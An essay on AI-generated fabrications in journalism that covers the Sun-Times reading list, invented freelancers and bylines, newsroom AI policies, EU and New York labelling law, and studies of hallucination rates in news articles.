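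Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote the list, had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and had not checked them. Bauder (2025) reports in *Fictional fiction* that he wrote on Facebook, "I am completely at fault here." He also told Beres and Warzel that he had submitted a first draft to King Features, which apparently sent it out without substantive changes.

King Features, which belongs to the publisher Hearst and sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers, accepted much less blame. It said that it strictly forbids AI-made content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI, and it dropped him. Bauder could not establish who at the company was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work, and the chief executive declined to comment for Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer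 Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) singled out one of the recommendations, *Tidewater*, a supposed novel by Isabel Allende. The ban on AI is irrelevant here, because a quick search would have shown an editor that the book did not exist, whoever had made it up.

A *Sun-Times* spokesman, Victor Lim, first distanced the paper from the guide, saying that the newsroom had neither created nor approved it. This was true, but the lack of approval was also the problem. He then conceded, in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that nobody at the company had reviewed it. The paper had historically not reviewed King's inserts because it "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process".

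Nine days after the story broke, Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's non-profit owner, went much further in an apology of more than 2,400 words, which listed five human mistakes, one of them her own. When she took the job in 2024, staff had asked her whether to keep buying the supplements, and she had quickly said yes. Her reasoning was "Let's not sacrifice any revenue", which Telander quotes with some amazement in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. She did not blame the software. In a passage that Belshaw reproduces in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, she wrote that "AI didn't submit the stories"; people did.

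The *Inquirer* called the use of AI "a violation of our own internal policies and a serious breach". It promised to look at better vetting of supplements and pointed out that its newsroom had not helped create this one, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* (2025). The newspaper thus treated Buscaglia's use of a chatbot as the breach and said little about its own decision to distribute the result under its logo.

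It isn't obvious how thoroughly a newspaper should check copy it has bought. Syndication is cheap because one company edits a text once for many clients, and it would have little point if every client had to check the text again. King Features therefore deserves more blame than the newspapers for failing to check the guide. But a client can ask what its supplier checks, and the *Sun-Times*, by its own account, just assumed that King Features had checked the guide. The paper also didn't mention that an outside company had made it. Readers could reasonably take the reading list for the paper's own advice, so the paper was responsible for it too.

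The new *Sun-Times* policy deals with most of this. Licensed material must be labeled with its source and must not look like the newsroom's own work, and a standards team now reviews it with newsroom editors. Arena Group, then the publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, responded more narrowly in 2023, after readers learned that some of its product reviewers did not exist. It blamed the outside supplier, AdVon, and ended the partnership.

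### Contributors who did not exist

King Features knew who Buscaglia was, but Wired had not established who "Margaux Blanchard" was when it published her feature about couples who marry online on 7 May 2025. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes Wired's own account, which says the writer responded to editing notes "promptly and amiably". But she could not supply the information that Wired's payment system needed, and she insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classed it as human writing. Only a closer look at its details showed that the story was invented.

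Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, had a similar experience in April 2026 with a column about the gig economy. The column seemed unremarkable, but the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. He then found that every social media link in the writer's email signature was dead or fake and the portrait was AI-generated. Tobitt reports that an editor at a company on the writer's CV had already detected the same trick.

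The bill exposed both impostors because whoever pays an invoice has to know who they are paying. The editors had been looking at the text, which read well. Kevin Edwards could have found most of his evidence before he published the column, probably in less time than it took to edit it.

Editors do have a decent case for leniency. They have to trust strangers to some extent, and in City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, one desk head at a British tabloid described "a blizzard" of AI pitches. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto who investigated another doubtful freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, said he could see why anyone would be fooled by her essay in the *Guardian*.

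Hune-Brown, though, became suspicious after commissioning an article from Goldiee, and could find no trace of her in the Canadian publications she claimed to have written for. Jacob Furedi of Dispatch had doubts about Blanchard as soon as he read her pitch. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue after its editors asked several writers about their sources and some supplied fake telephone numbers. Wired was deceived, but it was also at fault by its own standard. It admitted that Blanchard's story had not been through its fact-checking process properly and had missed the senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

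Business Insider has a weaker excuse. After removing its two Blanchard essays, it widened the search and ended up with 38 removals over doubts about the writers' identity or truthfulness. Dozens of doubtful first-person essays are harder to put down to bad luck than one impostor, and they suggest that the site was buying essays without checking who the writers were.

The Mississippi Free Press comes off better. An opinion column usually gives an editor less to check than a reported feature does. Kevin Edwards also wrote in *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author* that "the mistake was mine". He then pulled three more columns that showed similar signs before publication.

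A deceived publisher is therefore excused from blame only if ordinary checks would also have missed the fabrication. Even then, it has to explain what happened, as the *Telegraph* found with its untraceable banker.

Impostors can also be quoted as experts. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared more than 30 times within a few months in titles including Forbes, Vice and Glamour. Waugh (2026) could not verify that she exists, as reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her after her details turned out to be false. Journalists who find experts through such a service may well assume that it has vetted them, much as the *Sun-Times* did with King Features.

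### When the publisher invents the writer

Nobody deceived Ventures Media, the publisher of *Elle* in Belgium. Fact-checkers at VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, found that AI had wholly or partly generated more than half of the articles on the magazine's website over three months. The site credited them to Marta Peeters and Sophie Vermeulen, neither of whom exists. Vermeulen's portrait came from a website that generates faces. The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines* reports that at *Psychologies*, another Ventures Media magazine, a "Femke" whom the company had presented as a psychologist was credited with 44 of the 46 online articles in June.

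Ventures Media said the articles were part of a "test" and admitted that it had been wrong to call Femke a psychologist. It had first claimed that its editors proofread and edited the texts, but later removed the claim. The Brussels Times mentions no factual errors in the articles, but readers give a psychologist's advice extra weight because of her training, and no psychologist wrote these.

The organisation's responsibility is clearest in the Ventures Media case, since there was no freelancer or supplier to drop. Somebody at the company chose to put invented names and faces on the articles. Yet the reported consequences were the mildest of all the cases. The company deleted the profiles and labelled the texts. The Flemish Association of Journalists says a chief editor must be accountable for the final content, so the chief editor was the obvious person to ask.

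According to Tobitt, Clickout Media, which had recently taken over The Escapist and other gaming sites, fired up to 20 staff and replaced them with AI writers with fake portraits and biographies.

### AI writing that nobody showed to be false

In June 2026, *Tagesspiegel* suspended the columns of Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, who, unlike Sophie Vermeulen, is a real person. Nobody had shown at that point that the columns contained an invented quotation or event. DW reports that the newspaper objected because he had broken a binding rule that authors must do the judging, weighing and writing themselves. Casdorff agreed, saying that he should have disclosed the AI use and that the columns should therefore not have appeared.

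The case for deleting Mario Voigt's guest article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) seems weaker. Few readers imagine that a state premier drafts all his own articles, so the AI may have done a press officer's work. Readers want to know whether Voigt holds the views he signed. The FAZ learned of the AI use only after publication and then took the article down.

Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of Axel Springer, objected in a polemic against the FAZ, which he published under his own name and said he had prompted an AI to write. It called the deletion a "desperate attempt from the stagecoach-lobby to ban the automobile". Döpfner has a point, because AI help does not make an argument false, and voters may later want to hold a politician to his published views, which is harder once the text is gone. Readers would have learned more from a note above Voigt's article than from its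 removal.

But Döpfner's own article proves less than he suggests. He was open about how he had made it, whereas the complaint about Casdorff and Voigt is that they were not. The Presserat had reprimanded his company's German Business Insider for a similar lack of openness three months earlier, over an AI-written article published under a person's name.

Two Australian publications responded differently to the same writer's use of ChatGPT. Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, told the news site Crikey that she had used it to proofread, to suggest subheadings and sometimes to find better phrasing. Crikey removed her article and three earlier ones in the series because its guidelines prohibit AI. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, conceded that nobody had sent Tarnawsky the guidelines beforehand. *The Saturday Paper* kept her article online and added a note about her limited use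 of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

*The Saturday Paper* had the better solution. If newspapers delete AI-assisted prose in the same way as invented quotations, readers will suspect the worst of anything that disappears. *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI* (van den Broeck, 2026) describes how the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* recently parted quietly with a journalist who had reportedly used AI in an "unauthorised" way in dozens of articles, and removed the articles from its website. A headline from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, listed in *Will Journalism Survive AI and Algorithms?* (White, 2026), called the departure a resignation. "Unauthorised" could describe what Tarnawsky did or what Vandermeersch did, and someone who relied on one of the deleted articles needs to know which.

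### Does dismissing the writer settle the matter?

A publication has good reasons to part with a writer who invents quotations or passes them on unchecked. It can't easily trust that writer's next article, and the departure shows the rest of the staff that it enforces its rules. Ars Technica, King Features and *Le Soir* all parted ways with the writer involved. *The New York Times* also stopped using Alex Preston, a freelance critic whose AI tool had inserted passages from a *Guardian* review into his own, although it found no problems in his earlier reviews.

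Dismissing a writer leaves the next fabrication about as likely as before if the replacement is equally careless and nobody checks the work. At the *Sun-Times*, another careless writer's invented books would still have reached print, because nobody read the guide. A fake feature would have got past Wired just as easily, since the editor had skipped the check that might have caught it. A dismissal also doesn't find the other errors. King Features had already announced that it was dropping Buscaglia when *Sun-Times* journalists reported further mistakes in the guide.

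Buscaglia might have behaved better under better conditions. He wrote at night after a day job at the telecoms company AT&T, and he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words. He told Beres and Warzel that people who want so much content know he "can't write 48 stories". These conditions reduce his blame, but only partly, because he could have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes and dropped any he couldn't find.

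Staff cuts at the newspaper only partly explain the failure. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that the scandal followed a 20 percent cut to the editorial staff. Telander, who took a buyout himself after 30 years as a columnist there, argues that the paper's own journalists would once have produced the whole section. He is probably right that the *Sun-Times* bought the guide because it lacked money. But the arrangement with King Features predated Melissa Bell, and the paper had historically not reviewed the inserts. Even a full newsroom would not have caught the invented books if the circulation department never showed it the pages.

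Pressure is a poor explanation for what Vandermeersch did. Nobody above him seems to have demanded a newsletter at impossible speed, and he had more freedom than almost anyone in the company to write less and check more. Claims about his years as an executive would also count against him if true. O'Toole suspects that his enthusiasm for AI came from years of looking for ways to cut jobs and raise profits, and the Irish Times reports that current and former employees describe a reluctance to invest in original reporting during his time in charge.

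A writer's workload shifts blame upwards when somebody else set it and the writer had little room to refuse. This applies in part to Buscaglia and hardly at all to Vandermeersch. Yet the consequences seem to have been worse for Buscaglia. He said he was not sure his career would recover, while Vandermeersch temporarily lost a fellowship near the end of a distinguished career. The *Sun-Times* staff suffered too, although they had no part in the guide. Harrison Dupré reports in *Slop in Print* that their union said members were "horrified by this slop syndication".

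### What readers could learn from the notices

A reader who believed an article needs to know what was false in it, and a dismissal rarely provides that information. The notices and statements vary greatly in how much they reveal.

| Publication | What it did with the text | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| *Irish Independent* | Removed eight articles by Vandermeersch | That his employer was clarifying matters |
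| *Sun-Times* | Removed the guide from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for the print one | Who made it, further errors in it, and how the paper came to print it |
| *Inquirer* | Removed the guide from its digital edition | That a supplier's freelancer had used AI, against the paper's policy |
| Wired | Removed the story soon after publication and explained in August | That it was an AI fabrication, and which checks Wired had missed |
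| Business Insider | Removed 38 essays and replaced 19 author pages with notes | The fullest explanation went to staff, in a memo that reached the press |
| Mississippi Free Press | Left the page up without the text | On the page, only that the column "did not meet MFP's standards"; the full story in a separate note |
| *Elle* Belgium | Left the articles up | That AI had helped to generate them |
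| *Tagesspiegel* | Took the columns offline pending an examination | That AI had helped to write them, against the paper's rules |
| *Guardian* | Removed Goldiee's essay | That it had gone for "editorial standards reasons" |

The phrase "did not meet our standards" caused trouble at Ars Technica, and it remains popular. It is accurate, and it may be sensible for the first few hours, while editors are still finding out what happened. As a permanent explanation it is nearly useless, because it would fit an invented interview and an undisclosed spell-check equally well. The Mississippi Free Press wrote a frank account, but someone who follows an old link to the column finds the stock wording. *Elle*'s label mentions the tool but omits the more important fact that the authors were made up.

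The *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland*, a magazine for solicitors, did much better with an article by Goldiee. Its editor, Joshua King, told readers that the quotations were "likely to be fabricated" and apologised for the magazine's lapse as well as the writer's. He also contacted the people she had quoted. They need a public denial more than anyone, since an invented quotation can survive in copies and search results long after the original page is gone. A newspaper that deletes the article removes the most obvious place to say that Emily Bell never talked about "immersive understanding".

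## Newsroom rules and labelling law: what a promise of human review amounts to

A notice that an article "did not meet our standards" is more useful if readers can look up the standards. Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *Guardian* had issued guidelines on generative AI by the summer of 2023, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. Many newsrooms have followed, although an audit found no public AI policy at 186 of 200 sampled American outlets. Publishers often promise that a human will review AI output. Since August 2026, European Union law has exempted publishers that keep this promise from labelling AI-written text. It is much less clear what the human reviewer has to do.

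### What five sets of rules require

The strictest of the five is the science magazine Quanta's *AI Editorial Policy*, which rules out publishing stories "drafted or edited using AI". Business Insider is the most permissive. Feedbagel's *Business Insider Reportedly Allows Journalists to Use AI for Story Drafting*, an aggregator's summary, describes a memo in which editor-in-chief Jamie Heller let journalists use AI "like any other tool", including for first drafts.

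Ars Technica has published the guide it promised readers in February. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* lists it as *Our newsroom AI policy*, and Fisher introduced it as a reader-facing version of the site's internal policy. The other two texts are models for newsrooms to adapt. The Dutch journalists' union, NVJ, published *Modelrichtlijn AI in de Journalistiek*, and Poynter, an American journalism institute, published *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025).

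| Rules | AI-written text | Who checks it or answers for it | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine | None | Writers, editors, designers and producers are responsible for everything | That people create the content |
| Ars Technica (the rule Fisher restated in February) | Only as a demonstration | Direct quotations must reflect the source's words | A clear label on any AI material |
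| Business Insider | First drafts | The journalist whose name is on the story | Reportedly nothing |
| NVJ model | As support, with a journalist at the start and the end | A second person makes the final check; the chief editor answers for the result | That AI played a part, and for example how and why |
| Poynter template | Yes, including some chatbot answers that nobody has reviewed | Journalists are responsible, and "strive to verify" AI material | The policy itself |

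A strict ban does not always prevent fabrications. Nieman Lab reported that *Wired* had promised never to publish text written or edited by AI, yet the magazine printed the "Margaux Blanchard" feature in 2025. Ars Technica already had its rule when Edwards used ChatGPT. A ban only stops people who know they would be breaking it and don't want to. Whoever was behind "Blanchard" didn't care, and Edwards thought the words in his notes were Shambaugh's.

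Publishers also have reasons other than fabrication for a ban. Lichfield, who led the work on *Wired*'s policy in 2023, told Nieman Lab that AI "simply isn't very good for most of our purposes". That reason is weaker now that the models are much better. Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, gives more durable reasons in its *Policy on AI*. It wants texts that express one person's experience rather than something that merely "sounds" right, and it objects to the models' environmental impact and their use of authors' work without permission.

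The NVJ has the most useful rule for catching an invented quotation. Journalists must always check AI output for accuracy before publication and can never use it as the only basis for a published fact. Under that rule, Edwards would have had to go back to Shambaugh's blog instead of relying on ChatGPT's text. The model guideline doesn't mention quotations. Mediahuis's rules did, but apparently nobody applied them to Vandermeersch. The NVJ also addresses that problem by giving the final check to someone other than the person who produced the piece.

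However, the union does not specify what the final check involves, so a colleague who reads the piece and finds nothing odd has arguably complied. The NVJ calls its model a minimum standard but lets a newsroom's own rules take precedence, so a publisher can avoid it by writing weaker rules.

Under Poynter's weaker template, journalists only "strive" to verify AI material, and some of it may appear before anyone has looked at it, provided the tools have safeguards and the editorial team monitors them. This is probably the most a newsroom can honestly promise for a chatbot that answers readers directly, but it would be a poor rule for articles.

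The NVJ names no penalty for breaking its rules, and in practice penalties range from deleted articles at Crikey to dismissal at Ars Technica. Blame is even harder to assign where no rules exist. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* quotes the researcher Tomás Dodds on such a case in local news. He called it "the easy solution" to blame a journalist whose employer had "no clear guidelines, no clear structures and no training", though he accepted that there are basic things a journalist should know. Comparing a quotation with its source is surely one of them, with or without an AI policy. But a newsroom that hands out AI tools should at least teach its staff that a summary may attribute to people things they never said.

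*Isthmus*, a local outlet in Madison, Wisconsin, had broken the news. The case prompted its editor, Judith Davidoff, to draw up a policy with Dodds's help. He held two sessions with her staff on how they used AI.

### Reading, checking, approving and taking the blame

"Human review" can mean that an editor reads a text for clarity and fixes confusing paragraphs. It can also mean that somebody checks the text's claims against their sources, that somebody with authority approves publication, or that somebody accepts the blame if the text is false. People can do any one of these without the others. An editor at *Wired* read the "Blanchard" feature closely enough to send notes on it, but nobody checked it properly. Melissa Bell approved the purchase of the *Sun-Times* supplements, and nobody at the paper read them. Fisher took responsibility for false quotations after they had passed through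 his newsroom.

Only a comparison with the sources will reliably catch a well-written invented quotation, but publishers most readily promise to accept the blame. Quanta, Business Insider, Poynter and the NVJ all say in some form that journalists or editors remain responsible. This has some value, because a writer who expects to lose a job over a false quotation has a good reason to check it. But Edwards and Vandermeersch didn't check, even though both wrote about AI's failings for a living and had reputations to lose.

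A promise to accept blame also requires no work on the day of publication, whereas checking takes time on every story. An outsider can therefore test whether a publisher could be doing what it promises.

In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) counted at least 52 articles by Cris Tolomia on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. He put Tolomia's output at around 20,000 words a day, or about 385 words an article. At 52 articles a day, each gets just over nine minutes in an eight-hour day without a break, or just under fourteen in a twelve-hour day. That time has to cover finding the story, prompting the AI, choosing a picture, publishing and any review.

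Tolomia would have time to read all 20,000 words for sense, but not to check the facts. At 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary reading speed, the reading would take under an hour and a half. If each article contained ten facts worth checking and each took a minute, the checks alone would take eight hours and forty minutes.

That sum is a little unfair to Quartz, because Waugh describes most of the articles as rewrites of material from other sources. Someone could read a rewrite beside a 600-word original in about four minutes and would notice most of what the AI had added. Doing this for every article would take three and a half hours a day and leave about five minutes per article for everything else. One person could just about manage that, but would have no time to phone anyone and would not catch anything invented in the original.

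Colleagues may share the checking. Waugh also cites a detector called Made by Humans, which classed one Quartz feature as entirely AI-written. Press Gazette itself had launched the detector a month earlier (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*), so Press Gazette has an interest in the result. The calculation doesn't depend on the detector. To write 20,000 words in eight hours unaided, a reporter would have to type 42 words a minute without stopping to think.

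Quartz would find it very difficult to work under the NVJ model. A second person would have to make 52 final checks a day, and the union also says employers should not use AI to justify unrealistic production targets.

### What contributors promise

Publishers can also ask freelancers and suppliers to declare whether they used AI, or to give a warranty, a contractual guarantee that, for instance, the work is accurate and their own. If the guarantee is false, the publisher can claim its losses from the contributor. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises clients to review their contracts with journalists, agencies and distributors in light of the new EU rules, so that the duty to label falls on whoever makes the decisions.

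A declaration is most useful with an honest contributor who hasn't considered whether using AI is acceptable. If *Crikey* had given Tarnawsky a form that asked about AI, it would have learned that she used ChatGPT before it published her work, and the two could have agreed on what was acceptable. A promise did much less for King Features, which strictly forbade AI and received Buscaglia's reading list anyway. A declaration wouldn't have stopped "Margaux Blanchard", who would presumably have signed whatever *Wired* sent. If a poorly paid freelancer breaks the promise, the publisher can't recover much in damages.

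Editors would do better to ask contributors for a link, a recording or a telephone number for every quotation. This gives the editor something to check, and a careless contributor may discover a fabricated quotation while looking for its source. The Grind found its suspect writers in roughly this way.

Contributors also need to know the current rules. Jane Barrett, the head of product at Reuters, told the Columbia Journalism Review that publishers need to keep reviewing their policies because AI changes so fast. That is sensible for Reuters, but a freelancer who writes for five titles may then have five changing policies to follow. The NVJ says the chief editor must inform freelancers, which seems right, since a freelancer can't know when a policy has changed.

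### Article 50(4): check the text or label it

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires deployers to disclose that AI has generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

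The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret public interest broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health, consumer safety and cultural developments open to public debate. Under the guidelines, a text can inform the public through opinions as well as facts. They cover an AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision and a lifestyle article on how various diets affect a disease, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

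When a newspaper's editors use AI, the newspaper is the deployer, not its individual journalists. The newspaper is also the deployer when freelancers operate the AI on its behalf and under its control. But a company is not a deployer if it only commissions a piece of work, without deciding whether or how to use AI in it, or only distributes a text made by others.

This could leave a gap. Suppose the *Sun-Times* affair had happened in Europe under current law, and that a summer reading list counts as a matter of public interest. King Features had forbidden AI and the newspapers had only distributed the guide, so the duty to label would probably have fallen on Buscaglia alone. A press council would still have held the newspapers responsible for the invented books.

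Companies outside the EU can also be deployers if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output. Quartz is on the open web, so its Canadian owner, Redbrick, may well have to comply.

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, amended the Act but did not postpone this rule. The only extension under Article 50 was for developers of systems already on the market, who have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their systems' output in a machine-readable way under Article 50(2). Newspapers don't have to label AI texts they published before August, but they do have to label an older text if they publish it now and it doesn't qualify for the exemption.

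National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Fines can be far larger than any a press council could impose. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 June, fills in the details. Munch (2026) summarises the commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Deployers who sign agree to put an icon or label where readers will notice it at once. Developers who sign agree to mark their systems' output and provide a way to detect the marks. According to the European Commission, signatories to the developers' section include OpenAI, Anthropic and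 Google.

Those detectors may eventually help editors check outside copy, such as a freelancer's article, before paying for it. They would work much better on a 64-page supplement than on an invented quotation, because they need roughly 150 words to detect hidden marks in a text with even basic reliability. The two invented Shambaugh sentences would have been far too short.

By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the deployers' section. About a dozen appear to be news publishers, mostly in Lithuania and Greece, including Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia. Other publishers may see little reason to join, because they can claim the exemption using their existing editorial procedures.

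### Does the exemption reward editing or the appearance of editing?

One argument for the exemption is that it gives publishers a reason to edit. If labels put readers off, publishers will want to avoid them, and the legal way to do that is to check the text. The Commission has set a fairly demanding standard for human review. Somebody with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance, and fact-checking is "a minimum requirement". Correcting the grammar, quickly approving the text or merely having an editorial policy does not count. If anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after an editor has signed the text off, the exemption lapses. A newspaper whose website automatically rewrites approved articles would have to check them again or label them.

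The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* looks at five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. Under the Commission's standard, automated review does not count as human review, so such a newsroom in Italy or Croatia must either have a person check the facts or tell its readers about the AI.

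Critics can reply that a publisher may claim the exemption without reviewing the article properly. Readers see the same unlabelled article whether an editor spent an hour on it or ten seconds. Trade coverage has already treated the exemptions as the main news. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) describes four ways publishers may qualify for one.

The rules also leave room for a publisher to do very little. The Act allows "editorial control" as an alternative to human review, and the Commission defines this partly by an editor's authority to approve, alter or reject a text. An editor can have that authority without using it, although the Commission adds that a cursory approval is not enough. The Commission also allows media companies to rely on their existing procedures, but *Wired* skipped its good procedures and the *Sun-Times* had none for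 its supplements. Under the code, signatories need not document their review of individual texts. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires.

Which side is right will depend largely on who has the burden of proof. If an authority has to show that nobody checked an article, nominal editing will usually be enough. But if it asks the publisher for evidence, as IPSO asked the *Telegraph*, a publisher that can't describe a single check will struggle to defend itself. The Commission leans towards the second approach, since it expects deployers to show that they comply. A publisher could prepare with little effort by keeping a link or recording for each quotation, which would also help catch fabrications before publication.

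Strict enforcement, however, would mean a state authority asking to see a newsroom's notes, some of which identify confidential sources. The *Telegraph* cited confidentiality even to a regulator that the press itself had set up. Authorities will probably be cautious with newspapers for that reason, and so more likely to accept an editor's word. The exemption therefore seems likely to improve editing mainly at publishers that already take the law seriously.

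The Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls the legal duty of transparency the most consequential change for journalism in the provisions that took effect in August. The duty changes less for fabrications, because Article 50(4) concerns where a text came from. A newspaper can print an invented quotation without breaching Article 50(4) if it properly labels the text as AI-generated. It can also omit the label if an editor checked the text in good faith and missed the invention.

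The rule also doesn't settle the complaint about Casdorff. His columns would need no label today if an editor had checked the facts in them, but many readers would still assume that he had written every sentence himself. The Presserat's approach, which requires no label on AI text, leads to much the same result.

### New York's different test

New York's legislature has passed its own labelling bill, the FAIR News Act. It would require news organisations to disclose conspicuously when generative AI had substantially created their content, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The original bill also had sections on oversight of AI systems and protections for news workers. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), drops those headings but keeps the ones on transparency and enforcement. FastDemocracy's bill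 history records 53 Senate votes in favour. Its last entry is the Assembly returning the bill to the Senate on 5 June 2026, and it shows no signature by the governor, Kathy Hochul.

The bill would exempt a publisher from disclosure if the content is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects human authorship, so this exemption depends on how much of the text a person created, while the European exemption depends on whether a person checked it. The two can give opposite results. If an editor compares an AI summary with its source, finds every word accurate and changes nothing, the summary needs no label in the EU but probably would need one in New York. If a reporter thoroughly rewrites a chatbot's draft but leaves an invented quotation in it without checking, the EU would require a label, while New York probably would not, because the reporter's own writing is eligible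 for copyright.

The European test is better for readers worried about fabrications, because a text doesn't become more accurate when a person rewrites it. The New York test is closer to what Katzenberger wanted for opinion columns, where readers care about whose words they are reading.

Unions strongly support the bill. TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* lists the NewsGuild, the Writers Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among its backers. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative warns that the bill could raise First Amendment problems. The amendment protects the press from government interference and can also limit what the government can force a publisher to print.

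Hochul has shown that she takes such objections seriously. On 20 November 2026 she vetoed a separate bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta, among others, lobbied against it. Hochul objected that it applied to all generative AI, including artistic work that nobody takes as fact, and might conflict with free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news, but it would regulate newspapers directly.

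The vetoed bill would have warned the person using the chatbot, who in a newsroom is best placed to check the output. Edwards had little need of such a warning because he was a senior AI reporter.

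## Does human editing catch fabrications?

Article 50(4) and most newsroom policies rely on a person to review AI output before publication and notice any invented quotations. Researchers have rarely tested whether reviewers do notice them, and the few existing tests suggest that people who only read a text miss many errors. People who compare the text with its sources should do much better, but hardly anyone has measured how much better.

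The ideal measure would be the catch rate, the share of fabrications that editing removes before publication. Calculating it requires knowing how many fabrications the drafts contained and how many reached print, but most studies report only one of these numbers.

### Errors in drafts and errors in print

In the summer of 2025, chatbots made a fair number of mistakes when a reporter asked them about a set of documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. They asked three tools five questions, some broad and some about particular court cases, and gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents. One author then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and marked every plausible statement that the documents did not support.

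At least one such statement appeared in 4 of ChatGPT's 10 answers (40 percent), 6 of Gemini's 15 (40 percent), and 2 of the 15 (13 percent) from NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers. ChatGPT gave fewer answers because it accepted no more than 100 documents. The samples are small, and one more bad answer would have raised NotebookLM's rate to 20 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released much better models.

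The tools may keep making the same kinds of mistake even if their error rates change. They rarely invented names or figures, and only a few of the errors were fabricated quotations. More often the tools overinterpreted, for instance by presenting a senator's opinion as fact. Hagar and colleagues think such errors are harder to spot than a wrong date, because they sound plausible and fit the story a reader expects.

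In a much larger study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9 percent a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then checked 200 articles by hand and found hallucinations in 41 of the 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 that it had labelled human.

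The term "hallucination" doesn't strictly apply to human reporters. Russell and colleagues define it as fluent text that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source, and in practice they counted factual errors. One article put the share of American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, at 52 percent; the correct figure is 19 percent. Another said a scheme that expires in 2027 would end in 2030. The researchers list fabricated quotations among the typical errors but give no separate figure for them, so the 41 percent figure is not the share of AI-written articles that contain an invented quotation.

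One of their examples is close to what happened at Ars Technica. Most of the quotations in a *Suncoast News* report on a commissioners' meeting do not appear in the meeting's transcript, although many are near-paraphrases of things people said there. In another example, *The Advocate-Messenger* reported in an article about its own history that it still came out in print five days a week. It comes out twice a week, and anyone on the staff could have corrected this from memory, so the paper may not have edited the article at all.

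The comparison depends on Pangram's labels, and the paper was co-written by people from Pangram Labs, which benefits from evidence that newspapers need a detector. There are still reasons to trust the labels. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anybody had used ChatGPT. GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Random labelling mistakes would also mix the two groups, making the difference between them look smaller than it is.

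Other weaknesses are more serious. Russell and colleagues don't report who checked the 200 articles or whether the checkers could see the labels, and someone who knows that AI wrote an article may look harder for mistakes. Pangram also flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, against 1.7 percent at larger ones. A small paper with hardly any editors probably prints more errors with or without AI, so part of the difference between the AI-labelled articles and the others may come from the newsrooms. Because the samples had only 100 articles each, the true rates could plausibly lie between 32 and 51 percent for the AI-labelled articles and between 2 and 11 percent for the others.

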